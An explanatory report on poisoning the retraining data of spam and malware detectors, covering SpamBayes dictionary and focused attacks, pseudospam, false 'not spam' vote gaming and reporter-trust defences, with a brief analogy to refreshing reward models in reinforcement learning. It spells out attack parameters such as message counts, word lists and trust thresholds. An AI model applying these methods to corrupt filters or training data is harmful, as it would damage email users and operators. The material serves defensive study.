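# Poisoning the retraining data of spam and malware detectors, and what it implies for refreshing reward models

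## How detectors are retrained and what a poisoning attack is

Spam filters and malware detectors sort incoming emails or files into harmful and harmless ones. Older systems followed rules that experts wrote by hand, but many now use machine learning to derive their rules from a large set of examples, each with a label such as "spam" or "malware". Spammers and malware authors keep changing what they send, so operators retrain the detectors on new examples, many of which come from the attackers. An attacker who plans for this can slip past the current detector and also corrupt the next version. Security researchers call an attempt to corrupt a detector through its training data a poisoning attack.

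### What the detectors learn

SpamBayes, an open-source filter from the early 2000s, is a simple example. It splits each email into tokens (words and other short strings) and scores each token by roughly the probability that an email containing it is spam. Training mostly consists of counting how often each token appeared in spam and in ham, meaning legitimate email. To classify a new message, the filter combines the token scores as if tokens occurred independently, then compares the result with two thresholds. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Huang, Joseph et al., 2011) describes the three possible labels as spam, ham and unsure.

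A malware detector does the same job on files. *Trident* (Saul, Chia and colleagues, 2026) describes a common design for detecting malicious Windows programs. Software extracts static features, which it can compute without running the file: header fields, imported functions, text strings and a histogram of the raw bytes. A series of small decision trees, each built to correct the errors of the trees before it, then turns these features into a score. Other detectors run the file in a sandbox, an isolated environment, and record its behaviour, such as which processes it starts and which files it deletes. Static features take little computation, but they are easy to fake because an attacker can change many of them by adding code that does nothing.

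For both kinds of detector, training usually amounts to one calculation, which Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2010), in *The security of machine learning*, write as

$$f^* = \arg\min_{f} \sum_{(x,y)} \ell(y, f(x)) + \lambda\rho(f)$$

Here x is an item, y is its label and f(x) is the detector's verdict. The loss ℓ penalizes wrong verdicts on the training examples, and ρ, weighted by λ, penalizes needless complexity. The procedure picks the detector with the smallest total. Every example adds a term to the sum regardless of who supplied it, so an attacker who supplies examples can influence which detector is picked. The procedure also assumes stationarity, meaning that next month's mail will resemble the mail in the training set.

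### Why operators retrain

In practice, the data a detector meets stops resembling its training data fairly soon. This change over time is called drift, and it makes an old detector less accurate. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2018) describes how this happened with spam. Spammers misspelled the words that gave them away and padded their messages with words typical of legitimate mail. In 2005 they began putting the whole message inside an attached image, where filters that analysed text could not read it. Defenders responded with fingerprints of known spam images and software that extracts text from pictures, and spammers then covered the pictures in random noise.

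Malware changes over time as existing families acquire new variants and new families appear. Saul and colleagues measured how this affects detection, using a public collection of dated Windows files. They trained a decision-tree detector on files from September 2019 and earlier, then tested it on later files month by month. Within a year its F1 score, which combines the share of malware caught with the share of alarms that are correct, fell from 0.975 to 0.91. Even for families in the training data, the share of samples it missed rose from under 5% in the first nine months to about 15% in the last two.

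Retraining recovers much of this. When Saul and colleagues retrained the detector every month, adding a random 1% of the previous month's files with correct labels, the average share of malware caught rose from 93.6% to 95.8%. *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models* (Berruz Chungata, Jureček and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger gap. Models trained once reached at best 84% average accuracy, against 93% to 97% for models retrained on every new batch. These figures are weaker evidence because the task was to tell families of Android malware apart, with no harmless files involved, and because the researchers tuned each model on its own test batch, which inflates the scores of the retrained models more than those of the models trained once.

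Retraining is the usual answer to drift, though perhaps not the only one. Saul and colleagues' system, Trident, adds detection rules that a large language model wrote from sandbox reports, and its F1 score was still 0.975 at the end of the year without retraining. Trident needs a sandbox run for every file, which can take five minutes or more.

### The five steps of a retraining round

In a retraining round, the operator collects new data, selects and labels some of it, trains on it and releases the new model. An outsider has a different opportunity to interfere at each step.

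Collection is the step most exposed to attackers, because anyone who knows an email address can send mail to it, and malware authors produce the files that antivirus companies gather. Microsoft reported blocking 4.5 million new malware files a day in 2025.

No team of analysts could label that many files, so the operator selects a subset. Some operators pick samples that look unlike the existing training data. Operators often use the current model for part of the selection, which Huang and colleagues treat as a weakness in its own right. They studied a network monitor that discarded whatever its previous version had flagged and retrained on the rest, so any attack traffic that got through was used as an example of normal traffic when training the next version. A small personal spam filter may train on all available mail instead.

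Each message or file then needs a label, which may come from a user who clicks "spam", an analyst or another company's antivirus product. The true label for malware typically arrives late, as *Detecting Concept Drift in Evolving Malware Families Using Rule-Based Classifier Representations* (2026) notes. Huang and colleagues think it unlikely that people would deliberately mislabel mail in their own private filter, so an outsider would have to trick them. It is easier to trick someone into marking a legitimate message as spam than into marking spam as legitimate. With webmail, however, some account holders may themselves be attackers, and they can mislabel messages on purpose.

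Outsiders normally have no access to the training step. The US standards institute, NIST (2025), lists tampering with source code or model parameters among attackers' capabilities, but an attacker who poisons the training data doesn't need to do either. Knowing the algorithm helps, and researchers generally assume the attacker knows it. The code for SpamBayes, for example, was public.

Releasing a detector gives attackers feedback. Malware developers submit drafts to VirusTotal, a public service that checks files against many detection tools, and revise them until no tool flags them. A poisoner could test in the same way whether the poison had worked. Release also affects the data collected for the next retraining, because users notice some of a filter's mistakes more than others. They easily notice spam in the inbox and may correct it, but they often don't see a legitimate message in the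 spam folder, so that error goes uncorrected.

### Poisoning and evasion

Suppose a spammer wants to send the pitch "What watch do you want? Really, buy it now!" In an evasion attack, the spammer changes the message but not the filter. The spammer misspells the suspicious words or swaps them for rarer synonyms, and perhaps adds a paragraph of office small talk.

A poisoning attack changes the filter through its training data. In an example from Barreno and colleagues, the spammer first sends a harmless message: "Watch what you buy now! Do you really want it?" It contains the same words as the spammer's sales pitch in a different order, so a filter that scores single words gives both messages the same score. If the harmless message enters the training data as ham (legitimate mail), the spam scores of all those words fall at the next retraining, and the spammer then sends the original pitch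 unaltered. The attack works only if the operator retrains before the campaign starts, and it is much harder to lower the score of a word with a long record in spam, such as "Viagra".

Security researchers also call poisoning attacks "causative" and evasion attacks "exploratory", though the terms don't match exactly. Exploratory attacks include probing a detector just to learn how it works, and some attacks combine poisoning and evasion. In a backdoor attack, for example, the attacker plants a pattern through the training data and later includes the same pattern in the input they want the detector to let through.

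### A map of attacks

*Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2006) introduced the causative/exploratory distinction as one of three axes for classifying attacks on learning systems. This axis describes the attacker's influence. The watch message is causative because it changes the filter through retraining, while the misspelled pitch is exploratory because it only tries to get past the existing filter.

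Attacks also differ in the kind of harm they cause. In an integrity attack, something harmful gets through, such as the watch pitch in an inbox. In an availability attack, the detector makes so many errors, usually by blocking legitimate items, that it becomes useless or even harmful. A merchant might want a competitor's filter to block emailed orders. Spammers have a motive too, because a user who keeps losing real mail is likely to turn the filter off and will then see the advertisements. Barreno (2008), in *Evaluating the Security of Machine Learning Algorithms*, reports that controlling 1% of the training messages was enough to make SpamBayes unusable.

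The remaining axis is specificity. A targeted attack seeks a wrong verdict on one particular item, such as a spam message the attacker has already written. An indiscriminate attack succeeds if any item in a broad class gets the wrong verdict, as when a spammer has hundreds of variants and needs only one to pass. Real attacks can fall anywhere between these two extremes.

The axes are independent, which gives eight combinations. The examples below adapt the scenarios that Barreno and colleagues worked out in 2010.

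| | Integrity | Availability |
|---|---|---|
| Causative, targeted | Train the filter to pass one planned spam message | Train the filter to block one expected message, such as a rival's bid |
| Causative, indiscriminate | Train the filter to pass at least one of many spam variants | Train the filter to block ordinary mail in general |
| Exploratory, targeted | Disguise one chosen spam message | Forge one person's address as the sender of a spam campaign, so that bounces and angry replies bury that inbox |
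| Exploratory, indiscriminate | Try many disguises and use whichever gets through | Do the same to any of several inboxes |

Some of these cells have seen far more attacks than others. In 2011, Huang and colleagues observed that the known attacks by real spammers on working filters tended to be exploratory integrity attacks, which disguise spam to get it past the filter. Research on poisoning began a little later than research on evasion. NIST dates the first poisoning attacks to 2006, against a system that generated signatures for computer worms, and the first against spam classifiers to 2008.

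### What an attacker may control

How much a poisoner can achieve depends on how much control they have over the inputs, the labels, which samples are selected, and what share of the data is poisoned.

Attackers rarely have complete control over a detector's inputs. A spammer can write any message body but cannot fully control the route an email takes or the information that mail servers add. A malware author can change a program only in ways that keep it working. In some settings the attacker cannot even add examples. When a detector learns from hourly network traffic, each data point covers everyone's traffic for that hour, and the attacker can only add a little to it.

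The attacks available to an attacker depend partly on how the attack messages are labeled. In their SpamBayes experiments, Barreno and colleagues assumed that every attack message would be labeled spam, as it probably would be in practice. That labeling suits availability attacks, which aim to make the filter treat innocent words as signs of spam. Integrity attacks are much easier if the attacker can also get messages into the training set labeled as ham. An attacker who cannot control the labels can still use clean-label poisoning, in which every label is correct and the damage comes from the choice of examples, so checking the labels does not reveal it.

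An attacker who can predict which samples the operator will select can concentrate on producing those. Random selection removes most of that advantage and may not make the detector much worse. Saul and colleagues cite earlier work on the same Windows files in which random selection performed about as well as more complex methods.

The attacker's share, written ν, is the fraction of the new training data that the attacker supplies. A worst-case result by Kearns and Li from 1993, which Barreno and colleagues discuss, shows how small it can be. If an attacker has free control over a share ν of the examples, labels included, then in general no learner can guarantee an error rate of ε or better once

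$$\nu \ge \frac{\varepsilon}{1+\varepsilon}$$

For a target of 1% error, the guarantee disappears once the attacker controls just under 1% of the data. The theorem applies to a formal model of learning that not every real detector fits, and it assumes an ideal attacker, who may be far more capable than a spammer. Barreno and colleagues find it difficult to see how a detector could learn anything useful if the attacker had arbitrary control over all of the training data, although an operator can still make the attacker's task harder by combining several detectors and weighting them by past performance.

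Reinforcement learning can come close to that extreme by design. The model being trained, called the policy, produces outputs, and a reward model trained on human or AI judgements scores them. Training pushes the policy towards outputs with higher scores. As the policy changes, its outputs drift away from those the reward model learned from, so developers may carry out a reward refresh, which means retraining the reward model on judgements of the policy's recent outputs while the policy is still being trained. This loop resembles the spam filter's, with the policy in the sender's place and the reward model in the filter's. But a spammer supplies only some of the mail, whereas the policy supplies every output, though it usually doesn't determine the labels.

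## Crafted spam that teaches a filter to block legitimate mail

A spammer can damage a filter that retrains on incoming mail just by sending email. In *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (2008), Nelson, Barreno and colleagues designed two availability attacks on SpamBayes and measured how much legitimate mail the filter blocked as a result. The attacker sends spam full of ordinary words. When the filter retrains, it learns to associate those words with spam and becomes more likely to block legitimate messages that contain them.

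Nelson and colleagues assumed an attacker with little power, who writes the body of each message but does not control the headers, which record details such as the sender and route. Every attack message enters the training set correctly labeled as spam, since it is unsolicited mail from a stranger. The attacks are therefore a form of clean-label poisoning. Barreno doubts that any but the most sophisticated users could tell whether a particular spam message would harm their filter.

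In this scenario, an organisation retrains SpamBayes about once a week on everyone's mail. If it trains on all mail, every message the attacker sends enters the training data. Some users train only on the filter's mistakes, so an attacker targeting them would have to write messages that the current filter also misclassifies. Nelson and colleagues thought this was possible but did not test it.

### How SpamBayes scores a message

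SpamBayes computes a raw score for each token w from the number of spam and ham messages in the training set (N_S and N_H) and the number of each that contain w (N_S(w) and N_H(w)).

$$P_S(w)=\frac{N_S(w)/N_S}{N_S(w)/N_S+N_H(w)/N_H}$$

A token scores 0 if it has appeared only in legitimate mail and 1 if it has appeared only in spam. The filter counts the messages that contain a token, so repeating it within one message doesn't change its score.

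Raw scores are unreliable for rare tokens, so SpamBayes pulls them towards a neutral value:

$$f(w)=\frac{s}{s+N(w)}\,x+\frac{N(w)}{s+N(w)}\,P_S(w)$$

Here N(w) is the number of training messages, spam or ham, that contain the token, x is the neutral value and s is the weight it gets. Nelson (2010), in *Behavior of Machine Learning Algorithms in Adversarial Environments*, gives the defaults as x = 0.5 and s = 1. With these values, a word that has appeared once, in a spam message, scores 0.75 instead of 1. Without this smoothing, a spammer could easily get a message through by including one word that had appeared only in ham, because a single score of 0 would outweigh all the other scores.

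To judge a new message, SpamBayes takes up to 150 tokens whose scores lie furthest from 0.5 and ignores any between 0.4 and 0.6. It multiplies their scores together and applies a statistical test, Fisher's method, to work out how unusual such a small product would be if the scores were random. The result is a number S, which falls towards 0 when many tokens point to ham. The same calculation on one minus each score gives H, which falls towards 0 when many tokens point to spam. The message score is

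$$I=\frac{1+S-H}{2}$$

By default, SpamBayes labels a message ham if I is at most 0.15, spam if it is above 0.9, and unsure in between. A message with strong evidence on both sides has low S and low H, so its I is near the middle of the range.

Nelson and colleagues count labelling legitimate mail "unsure" as an error nearly as bad as labelling it "spam". If unsure mail goes to its own folder, the user has to search that folder for legitimate messages, and if it stays in the inbox, a lot of spam stays there too.

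### Why rare words are the easiest to poison

Suppose the training set holds 5,000 ham and 5,000 spam messages, and the name of a small supplier has appeared in 20 of the ham messages and none of the spam. Its raw score is 0. The attacker sends 100 messages that contain the name, and all of them enter the training set as spam. The score becomes

$$P_S(w)=\frac{100/5100}{100/5100+20/5000}\approx 0.83$$

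The attacker has supplied about 1% of the training set and turned a word from strong evidence of ham into fairly strong evidence of spam. A common word's score is much harder to change. If the word has appeared in 500 ham and 50 spam messages, the same 100 attack messages raise its score only from 0.09 to 0.23, so it still counts as evidence of ham. Smoothing barely changes these figures. Words that the attacker leaves out become slightly less suspicious, because the total number of spam messages has grown while the number containing those words has not.

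The effect on a whole message depends on how many of its words the attacker has included in the attack messages. An email whose score depends only on ten words like the supplier's name scores practically 0 before the attack. If the 100 attack messages contain five of those words, the score rises to about 0.20 and the filter labels the email "unsure". If they contain all ten, the score rises to about 0.99 and the filter labels it spam.

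Adding a word to an attack message does not change the scores of the other words in it, and raising a word's score generally raises the score of any email that contains it. An attacker who wants to block as much mail as possible should therefore include every word that might appear in the victim's mail. No message can contain every possible string, so in practice the attack depends on what the attacker knows about that mail.

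### The dictionary attack

An attacker who knows only the victim's language can put an entire word list into each message. Nelson and colleagues tried two lists: the 98,568 words in the Aspell spelling checker, and the 90,000 most frequent words in a collection of posts from Usenet, an early network of discussion groups. They trained SpamBayes on 10,000 messages, half of them spam, from a public research collection based on email from the energy company Enron. Then they added attack messages and tested the filter on ham it had not seen.

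With 101 attack messages, or 1% of the training set, the Usenet list caused SpamBayes to misclassify 36% of legitimate mail as spam or unsure. When Nelson reran the experiment for his dissertation, the rate was 37% with the Usenet list and 18% with the Aspell list, which lacks slang and common misspellings. Using only the 25,000 most frequent Usenet words gave a rate of 19%, slightly more than the Aspell list, which is almost four times as long.

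Nelson also simulated an attack covering every possible token, and it spoiled 96% of ham. The gap between 37% and 96% is presumably due to names, private jargon and header details that no public word list contains.

Nelson and colleagues acknowledge that the figure of 1% makes the attack sound smaller than it is. With 204 messages, the Usenet attack contained about 6.4 times as many tokens as the original training set, and the Aspell attack about 7 times as many. Those ratios imply that each attack message was around 300 times as long as an average original message.

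An operator could refuse to train on very long messages. Fewer than 1% of the ham messages in the research collection had more than 5,000 tokens, though its compilers had removed many attachments. Nelson rightly objects that an attacker could split the word list across shorter messages, but the attacker would then need many more of them. Including each of 90,000 words in 101 messages, with a limit of 5,000 words per message, takes about 1,800 messages, or around 15% of the training set instead of 1%.

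### The focused attack

Some attackers want to block a single email. Nelson and colleagues imagine a contractor who wants to stop a customer from reading a rival's bid. The contractor sends the customer spam containing the names of the rival, its products and its employees, along with phrases from the standard bid template if there is one. These messages can be of normal length, so a size limit would not catch them. They also contain mostly the kind of distinctive words whose scores change most.

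To test this, the researchers picked 20 legitimate emails at random as targets and used a training set of 5,000 messages, half of them spam. They added 300 attack messages for each target. (The paper gives this as 16% of the original training set, but 300 is 6% of 5,000.) When the attacker had a 30% chance of guessing each word in the target, the filter's verdict changed for 60% of the targets. Twenty targets is a small sample, and 300 messages is a lot to send to one mailbox. With 100 messages and a 50% chance of guessing each word, the attack succeeded against only 32% of targets.

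Nelson's rerun produced a much stronger effect. When the training set of 10,000 messages included 101 attack messages and the attacker knew half of each target's tokens, the filter classified more than 90% of targets as spam or unsure. Unlike the earlier experiment, the rerun used only targets with more than 100 tokens and fixed the fraction of each target's tokens that the attacker knew, instead of leaving it to chance. The attack may therefore work less well on short emails.

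Another of his experiments used a training set of only about 1,000 messages, so 1% was about ten attack messages. The table shows the results for the targets, averaged over 35 attacks.

| Share of the target's tokens known | Still ham | Unsure | Spam |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 78% | 22% | 0% |
| 30% | 30% | 65% | 5% |
| 50% | 6% | 71% | 23% |
| 90% | 0% | 21% | 79% |
| 100% | 0% | 14% | 86% |

An attacker who knows a third to a half of the tokens in a target email can usually get the filter to label it "unsure", in which case the victim may still find it. Reliably sending it to the spam folder requires knowing nearly all of the tokens. A rival might know that many if the email follows a template, but rarely otherwise.

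### When attack mail ends up labelled as ham

Both attacks above assume that the attacker's messages are always labeled "spam". *Misleading Learners* (Nelson et al., 2009) drops that assumption and adds an attack that gets spam into the inbox. In this attack, which Nelson's dissertation describes and calls pseudospam, the spammer sends messages that advertise nothing and take their text from newspaper articles, books or real correspondence, but have the headers typical of the spammer's usual mailings. Some recipients will mistake these messages for legitimate mail or not bother to report them, so the messages enter the training set as ham. The filter then learns to treat those headers as a sign of ham and lets the spammer's later advertisements through.

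SpamBayes' design made this sort of mistake easy. According to SpamBayes' *Frequently Asked Questions* (2009), the web page for training the filter preselected "ham" or "spam" for each message based on the filter's own verdict, and the user corrected the occasional mistake. A bland message that the filter had passed would therefore count as ham unless the user changed the selection.

In Nelson's test, SpamBayes originally missed about 10% of the spam that carried the chosen headers. Once pseudospam made up 1% of the training set, the filter missed more than 80%. Other spam was mostly unaffected because its headers were different. Nelson also tested the case where users recognised the pseudospam and labelled it correctly. The spammer then lost the main benefit, but the filter's error rate on ordinary spam still rose to nearly 15% as the number of attack messages grew.

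Nelson admits that there is less reason to worry about pseudospam than about the other two attacks, because it depends on users making mistakes. The 80% figure also applies only if every pseudospam message in the training set is labelled "ham". If users caught half of them, the spammer would have to send more, and the correctly labelled half would train the filter to associate the same headers with spam.

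### The dispute over "Bayesian poisoning"

Developers of spam filters had been arguing about such attacks for years under the name "Bayesian poisoning". Filters like SpamBayes are called Bayesian because they use Bayes' rule to turn word counts into probabilities. John Graham-Cumming, who worked on a Bayesian filter called POPFile, reviewed the argument in *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?*, published in the trade magazine *Virus Bulletin* (Graham-Cumming, 2006). He noticed that people's opinions matched their products. Postini and Cloudmark, which sold other kinds of filter, said that poisoning worked. Process Software, which sold a Bayesian filter, said that it had little effect, as did Paul Graham, the programmer who had popularised the Bayesian approach.

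Graham's argument was about evasion, in which spammers add innocent words to an advertisement to get it past the current filter. He said that to outweigh the suspicious words, a spammer needs words that are especially innocent for that recipient, such as the names of friends, and has no way of knowing them. This is a good argument against evasion but a weaker one against the dictionary attack, where the attacker can include all the likely words without knowing which ones matter. It still has some force there, since the words missing from public lists seem to have protected a good deal of mail in Nelson's tests.

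There was less evidence on poisoning itself. In a 2004 technical report, Stern, Mason and Shepherd added common English words to the spam they used to train and test a filter. The share of blocked messages that were spam fell from 84% to 67% in one test and from 94% to 84% in another, so the filter was blocking more legitimate mail.

Graham-Cumming instead flooded a filter with spam messages that each contained one meaningless eight-letter word, hoping to dilute the evidence against real spam words. It took 341,700 extra messages to get 101 of 3,417 real spam messages through, and the filter became slightly better at recognising legitimate mail. He concluded that Bayesian poisoning was real, "but either impractical or defeatable".

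Five months later, Graham-Cumming helped find an attack that took much less effort, this time on his own filter, POPFile. Unlike SpamBayes, POPFile counts every repetition of a word. In *Blinding POPFile via a single-word attack*, Guillion and Graham-Cumming (2006) exploited this by adding the word "one" 1,000 times to an ordinary drug advertisement. "One" was only slightly more common in ham than in spam, but the repetitions outweighed everything else and POPFile let the message through.

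A spam message that gets past the filter has evaded it, but it poisons the filter only when the user notices the mistake and reclassifies the message as spam, as POPFile's users were supposed to do. If the message repeats a word 1,000 times, the correction adds 1,000 to that word's spam count. Guillion and Graham-Cumming sent three spam messages padded with many repetitions of "thanks", "next" and "end", and corrected POPFile's verdict on each. POPFile then blocked a genuine email whose sender said thanks and promised to look at something next week. They had chosen the words to match that email, but they pointed out that a spammer who sent hundreds of messages with random common words could happen to use the same ones. A simple remedy is to limit how often a single message can add to a word's count, or to ignore very common words.

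The developers also disagreed about cost. In the newsgroup post *spam classification breaker*, Rubin (2004) quoted SpamBayes's original author, Tim Peters, who accepted that a spammer could copy innocent words from a person's posts to public mailing lists. Peters thought this would cost far more than sending one message to millions of people and would produce a poor sales pitch. Rubin replied that most spammers already seemed to send each victim a slightly different message. In the same thread, Graham-Cumming (2004) quoted another SpamBayes developer, Skip Montanaro, who thought that the programs spammers use to collect addresses could easily collect suitable words from the same web pages.

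Peters' argument about cost makes sense for someone advertising to millions, but not for the contractor in the focused attack, who has nothing to advertise and needs to reach only one mailbox.

When Nelson and colleagues published their results, Justin Mason, a co-author of the 2004 technical report, posted the abstract to the SpamBayes mailing list (Mason, 2008, *interesting paper*). He thought the dictionary attack was very similar to the one in his own report, and said he had not seen spammers use it in the four years since. He suggested limiting the number of tokens the filter learns from any one message. The paper had two defences, one that rejects training messages that measurably worsen the filter and one that adjusts the thresholds, and he thought the first might be worth adopting.

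Nelson later presented some evidence that people had tried such attacks. His dissertation reproduces four messages that his colleagues received between 2006 and 2010. They consist largely of unconnected words, and one begins "brocade crown bethought chimney". At least some advertise nothing. Nelson regarded them as possible attacks, but the senders' intentions are unknown. He had not seen such messages in the numbers needed to poison a large service such as Gmail or Hotmail.

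It is also unclear how far the SpamBayes results apply to other filters. *Availability Attack Case Study* (2019), a textbook chapter that still uses SpamBayes as its test case, notes that BogoFilter, the Thunderbird email program and the learning component of SpamAssassin all use the same underlying algorithm. But SpamAssassin combines that component with hand-written rules and other checks, so Barreno expected the attacks to have only a small overall effect on it. None of these experiments tested the filters that large email providers run in 2026, so the error rates above do not measure how those filters would respond to the same attacks.

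## False "not spam" reports

Pseudospam works only when real users mistake a spammer's bland messages for legitimate mail. On a free webmail service, spammers can avoid relying on real users by opening their own accounts, sending spam to those accounts and clicking "not spam". They then control the labels as well as the messages, so the messages can be ordinary advertisements.

### What a vote is worth

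*The War Against Spam* (Taylor, Fingal and Aberdeen, Google, around 2007) describes how Gmail used clicks on its "Report Spam" and "Not Spam" buttons. The clicks supplied labels for training the filter and counted towards a reputation score for each source of mail, such as a domain or an IP address (the network address of the sending computer). The filter's own classifications of earlier messages also counted towards the score.

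*Sender Reputation in a Large Webmail Service* (Taylor, 2006) had already described how Gmail calculated and used the score. According to *Gmail's spam filtering* (Metro, 2007), a summary written for a mailing list, the score ran from 0% for a source that sent only spam to 100% for one that sent none. Gmail treated mail from sources below about 5% as spam and mail from sources above about 80% as legitimate, and used a statistical filter on the rest. Buchheit (2007), the creator of Gmail, gave eBay's score as 98.2, which was high enough for Gmail to whitelist its mail. A spammer who could push a domain's score that high would not need to disguise the messages.

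An attacker can try to poison a spam filter with relatively few false "not spam" reports, because honest users submit so few. Taylor and colleagues note that many users hardly ever look in their spam folder. Zheleva, Kolcz and Getoor (2009), in *Trusting Spam Reporters*, found about 1.5 million "spam" reports a day and 30,000 "not spam" reports a day in a sample from a large email provider. An attacker who added 30,000 false "not spam" reports a day to that sample would have submitted half of the "not spam" total, while the same number of false "spam" reports would have made up only 2% of the "spam" total.

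The false votes also meet little opposition at first. Users normally report spam from the inbox and mark legitimate mail as "not spam" from the spam folder. While a campaign sits in the spam folder, recipients who dislike it have nothing to correct, so it receives only "not spam" votes. Some providers give these votes extra weight. Word to the Wise, a consultancy that advises bulk senders, describes providers that put a new sender's mail in the spam folder to see whether recipients care enough to retrieve it.

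Once the mail starts reaching inboxes, the filter may treat unreported messages as legitimate. Users report only the filter's mistakes, so engineers have to take their examples of correctly sorted mail from messages that nobody reported. Taylor and colleagues warn that if fewer than half of recipients report a new kind of spam, most copies of it could enter the training data as legitimate mail. They used various rules of thumb to reduce the problem. If a spammer's false votes get a campaign into inboxes, the unreported copies could therefore add many more false labels than the spammer's own accounts supplied.

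This advantage may not last, since figures from Zheleva and colleagues suggest that users are much more willing to report spam in the inbox than to search the spam folder. Taylor and colleagues say that reputations could change very quickly. The spammer probably gains time to deliver more mail before the score falls.

### Vote gaming

In June 2010, Microsoft sued Boris Mizhen and others, alleging that they had opened millions of Hotmail accounts and hired people to mark spam as legitimate (Scarrow, 2010, *Using All the Tools at Our Disposal to Stop Spam Scams*). MediaPost's *Microsoft Sues Alleged Spammer For Circumventing Filters* adds that the defendants allegedly used the accounts to move up to 200,000 messages a day out of junk folders. An associate of Mizhen then allegedly cited the resulting statistics to Microsoft as evidence that people wanted the mail, and Microsoft unblocked it.

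These were allegations, and Mizhen did not respond to MediaPost's request for comment. If they are accurate, the votes misled Microsoft's staff as well as its software. Manual review would not have helped much, because the reviewers relied on the same votes as the filter.

A spammer can also use other people's accounts. Ramachandran, Dasgupta and colleagues (2011), in *Spam or ham?*, studied what they called a "vote gaming attack" in four months of voting data from a large webmail provider. The spammer uses bots to operate a large collection of hijacked webmail accounts. When spam arrives in these accounts, the bots vote "not spam" on it. The provider then records the messages as legitimate, which protects the reputation of the IP addresses that sent them, so they can keep sending spam to everyone else for longer.

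Ramachandran's dissertation, *Mitigating spam using network-level features* (2011), describes false "not spam" reports as one of several ways spammers defeat reputation systems based on IP addresses. Spammers also look up which addresses are on blocklists and send from address space they have hijacked.

Existing detection methods missed the voting accounts. Those that Ramachandran and colleagues used for comparison looked for accounts that bots use to send spam, but an account can vote without sending anything. A single false vote also looks like an honest user correcting a mistake, so detection has to rely on patterns across many accounts. The researchers developed a clustering method, which groups accounts that behave alike, and made it efficient enough to run on a large provider's data.

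Their method flagged 1.1 million accounts as potentially compromised, with a false positive rate of 0.17%. They rated it nearly ten times more effective than the earlier clustering methods. A false positive rate usually means the share of honest accounts wrongly flagged, so for a provider with 100 million honest accounts, 0.17% would be 170,000. It would be safer for a provider to ignore the votes of flagged accounts than to close them. The 1.1 million figure also doesn't measure how much spam those accounts' votes let through.

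Gmail faced similar attacks some years later. Bursztein (2018), who worked on Google's defences against abuse, reported in *Attacks against machine learning* that some of the most advanced spammer groups regularly tried to mislead Gmail's filter by reporting huge amounts of spam as "not spam". He counted at least four large attempts between the end of November 2017 and early 2018. He called this "model skewing", because the attackers wanted to shift the classifier's learned boundary between good and bad mail.

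Bursztein's account is good evidence that spammers were deliberately trying to poison a major filter's training data. Nobody could establish that intent for the strange word-list emails in Nelson's dissertation. The account isn't evidence that the spammers succeeded, because Bursztein doesn't say how many reports or accounts any of the four attempts involved, or whether more spam reached inboxes. Gmail combined several classifiers with a reputation system, so even a badly skewed classifier might have had a limited effect. His recommendations include limiting how many examples each user can contribute and testing a new classifier before release.

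### False reports against legitimate senders

People can also use the buttons to get someone else's mail blocked. Bursztein calls the general practice "feedback weaponization" and lists revenge and harming competitors among the motives. His examples come from outside email. In 2017, a group from the message board 4chan left thousands of one-star ratings for CNN's app to lower its ranking in app stores. He also shows a post from a black-market forum about how to "use Google" to take out a competitor.

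Personal email is fairly safe from false reports. Zheleva and colleagues point out that attackers would have to report the same message or a very similar one, and are unlikely to have a copy of a private email. Newsletters are easier targets because anyone can subscribe, and honest recipients already disagree about whether they are spam. If false reports get a newsletter classified as spam, a system that scores its users' reliability may then penalise subscribers who report it as not spam.

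Providers' current rules make complaint rates important to legitimate senders. Google includes the user-reported spam rate in the compliance checks it shows to everyone who sends mail to Gmail. Suped, an email-monitoring company, reports that bulk senders with a rate above 0.3% cannot get Google's help with delivery problems, and that Gmail began enforcing its sender rules more strictly in November 2025. Google applies its bulk-sender rules to domains that send close to 5,000 messages a day to personal Gmail accounts. If the rate is reports divided by messages, 16 hostile subscribers who report every issue of a daily newsletter could put a sender of that size over the limit. A newsletter with a million readers would be much harder to harm this way.

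Bursztein advises providers to check whether feedback is authentic and combine it with other evidence before punishing anyone. He also warns against assuming that whoever benefits from fake approval arranged it. Google had seen many cases in which attackers promoted other people's legitimate content, either to hide their own activity or to get the owner penalised.

Spamtraps provide evidence that doesn't depend on votes. A spamtrap is an email address that no real person uses, so any mail it receives is probably unsolicited. Krebs on Security's *GOP Cries Censorship Over Spam Filters That Work* (2025) reports that WinRed, a Republican fundraising platform, asked the blocklist operator SURBL why it had marked some of WinRed's assets as a risk. SURBL's Dijkxhoorn blamed the address lists fundraisers were using and said that many of SURBL's trap domains were publicly listed only in domain registration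 records. An attacker who discovered a trap address could still sign it up for a mailing list, so spamtraps work only while they remain secret.

### Weighting reporters by their record

Gmail's score, as Metro summarised it, rated senders and pooled the votes of all users. A provider can also rate the people who vote, and give a new account's votes less weight than those of an account with a long record of accurate reports. Vipul's Razor, a network through which users share fingerprints of known spam, did this in the early 2000s.

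In *Interview with Vipul Ved Prakash* (Haskins, 2005), Razor's author explained how the system worked. Each fingerprint had a confidence value from −100 (legitimate) to 100 (spam), which depended on how many trusted users had reported the message and how trusted each one was. A "not spam" report from a trusted user pushed the value towards −100. When trusted users largely agreed about a message, Razor gave a trust point to a few of those who had reported it correctly and took one or more points from some of those who had disagreed. The first trusted users were Prakash, his colleagues and some early users, and others earned trust by agreeing with them.

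As Prakash said, an attacker could still gain trust, but only by first reporting spam correctly. Jordan R. (2002), another Razor developer, wrote that users were trying to game the trust system every day and that it was holding up extremely well. But the developers kept the algorithm secret, so outsiders could not check this.

Zheleva and colleagues published a similar system in full. Each user has a trust score T between 0 and 1, starting at 0. A correct spam report raises it, at most once a day:

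$$T_{\text{new}} = T + \alpha(1-T)$$

Reporting a message as "not spam" when trusted users have identified it as spam lowers the score, with no daily limit:

$$T_{\text{new}} = T - \beta T$$

The provider chooses α and β, both between 0 and 1, and trusts users whose score passes a threshold θ. An attacker who earns a reward every day therefore needs at least

$$n = \frac{\log(1-\theta)}{\log(1-\alpha)}$$

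days to become trusted. With α = 0.1 and θ = 0.9, that is 22 days. If β is 0.9, one false "not spam" report then cuts a score of 0.9 to 0.09, and the attacker needs another three weeks to recover.

Less strict settings offer little protection. In their main test on real reports, which assumed no attackers, Zheleva and colleagues used α = 0.3 and θ = 0.3. They classified a message as spam when the combined trust of its reporters exceeded 0.2% of the number of trusted users. One trial ended with 2,558 trusted users, so a combined trust of just over 5.1 was enough. An account has a trust score of 0.51 after two days of rewards, so 11 such accounts could have got a newsletter classified as spam.

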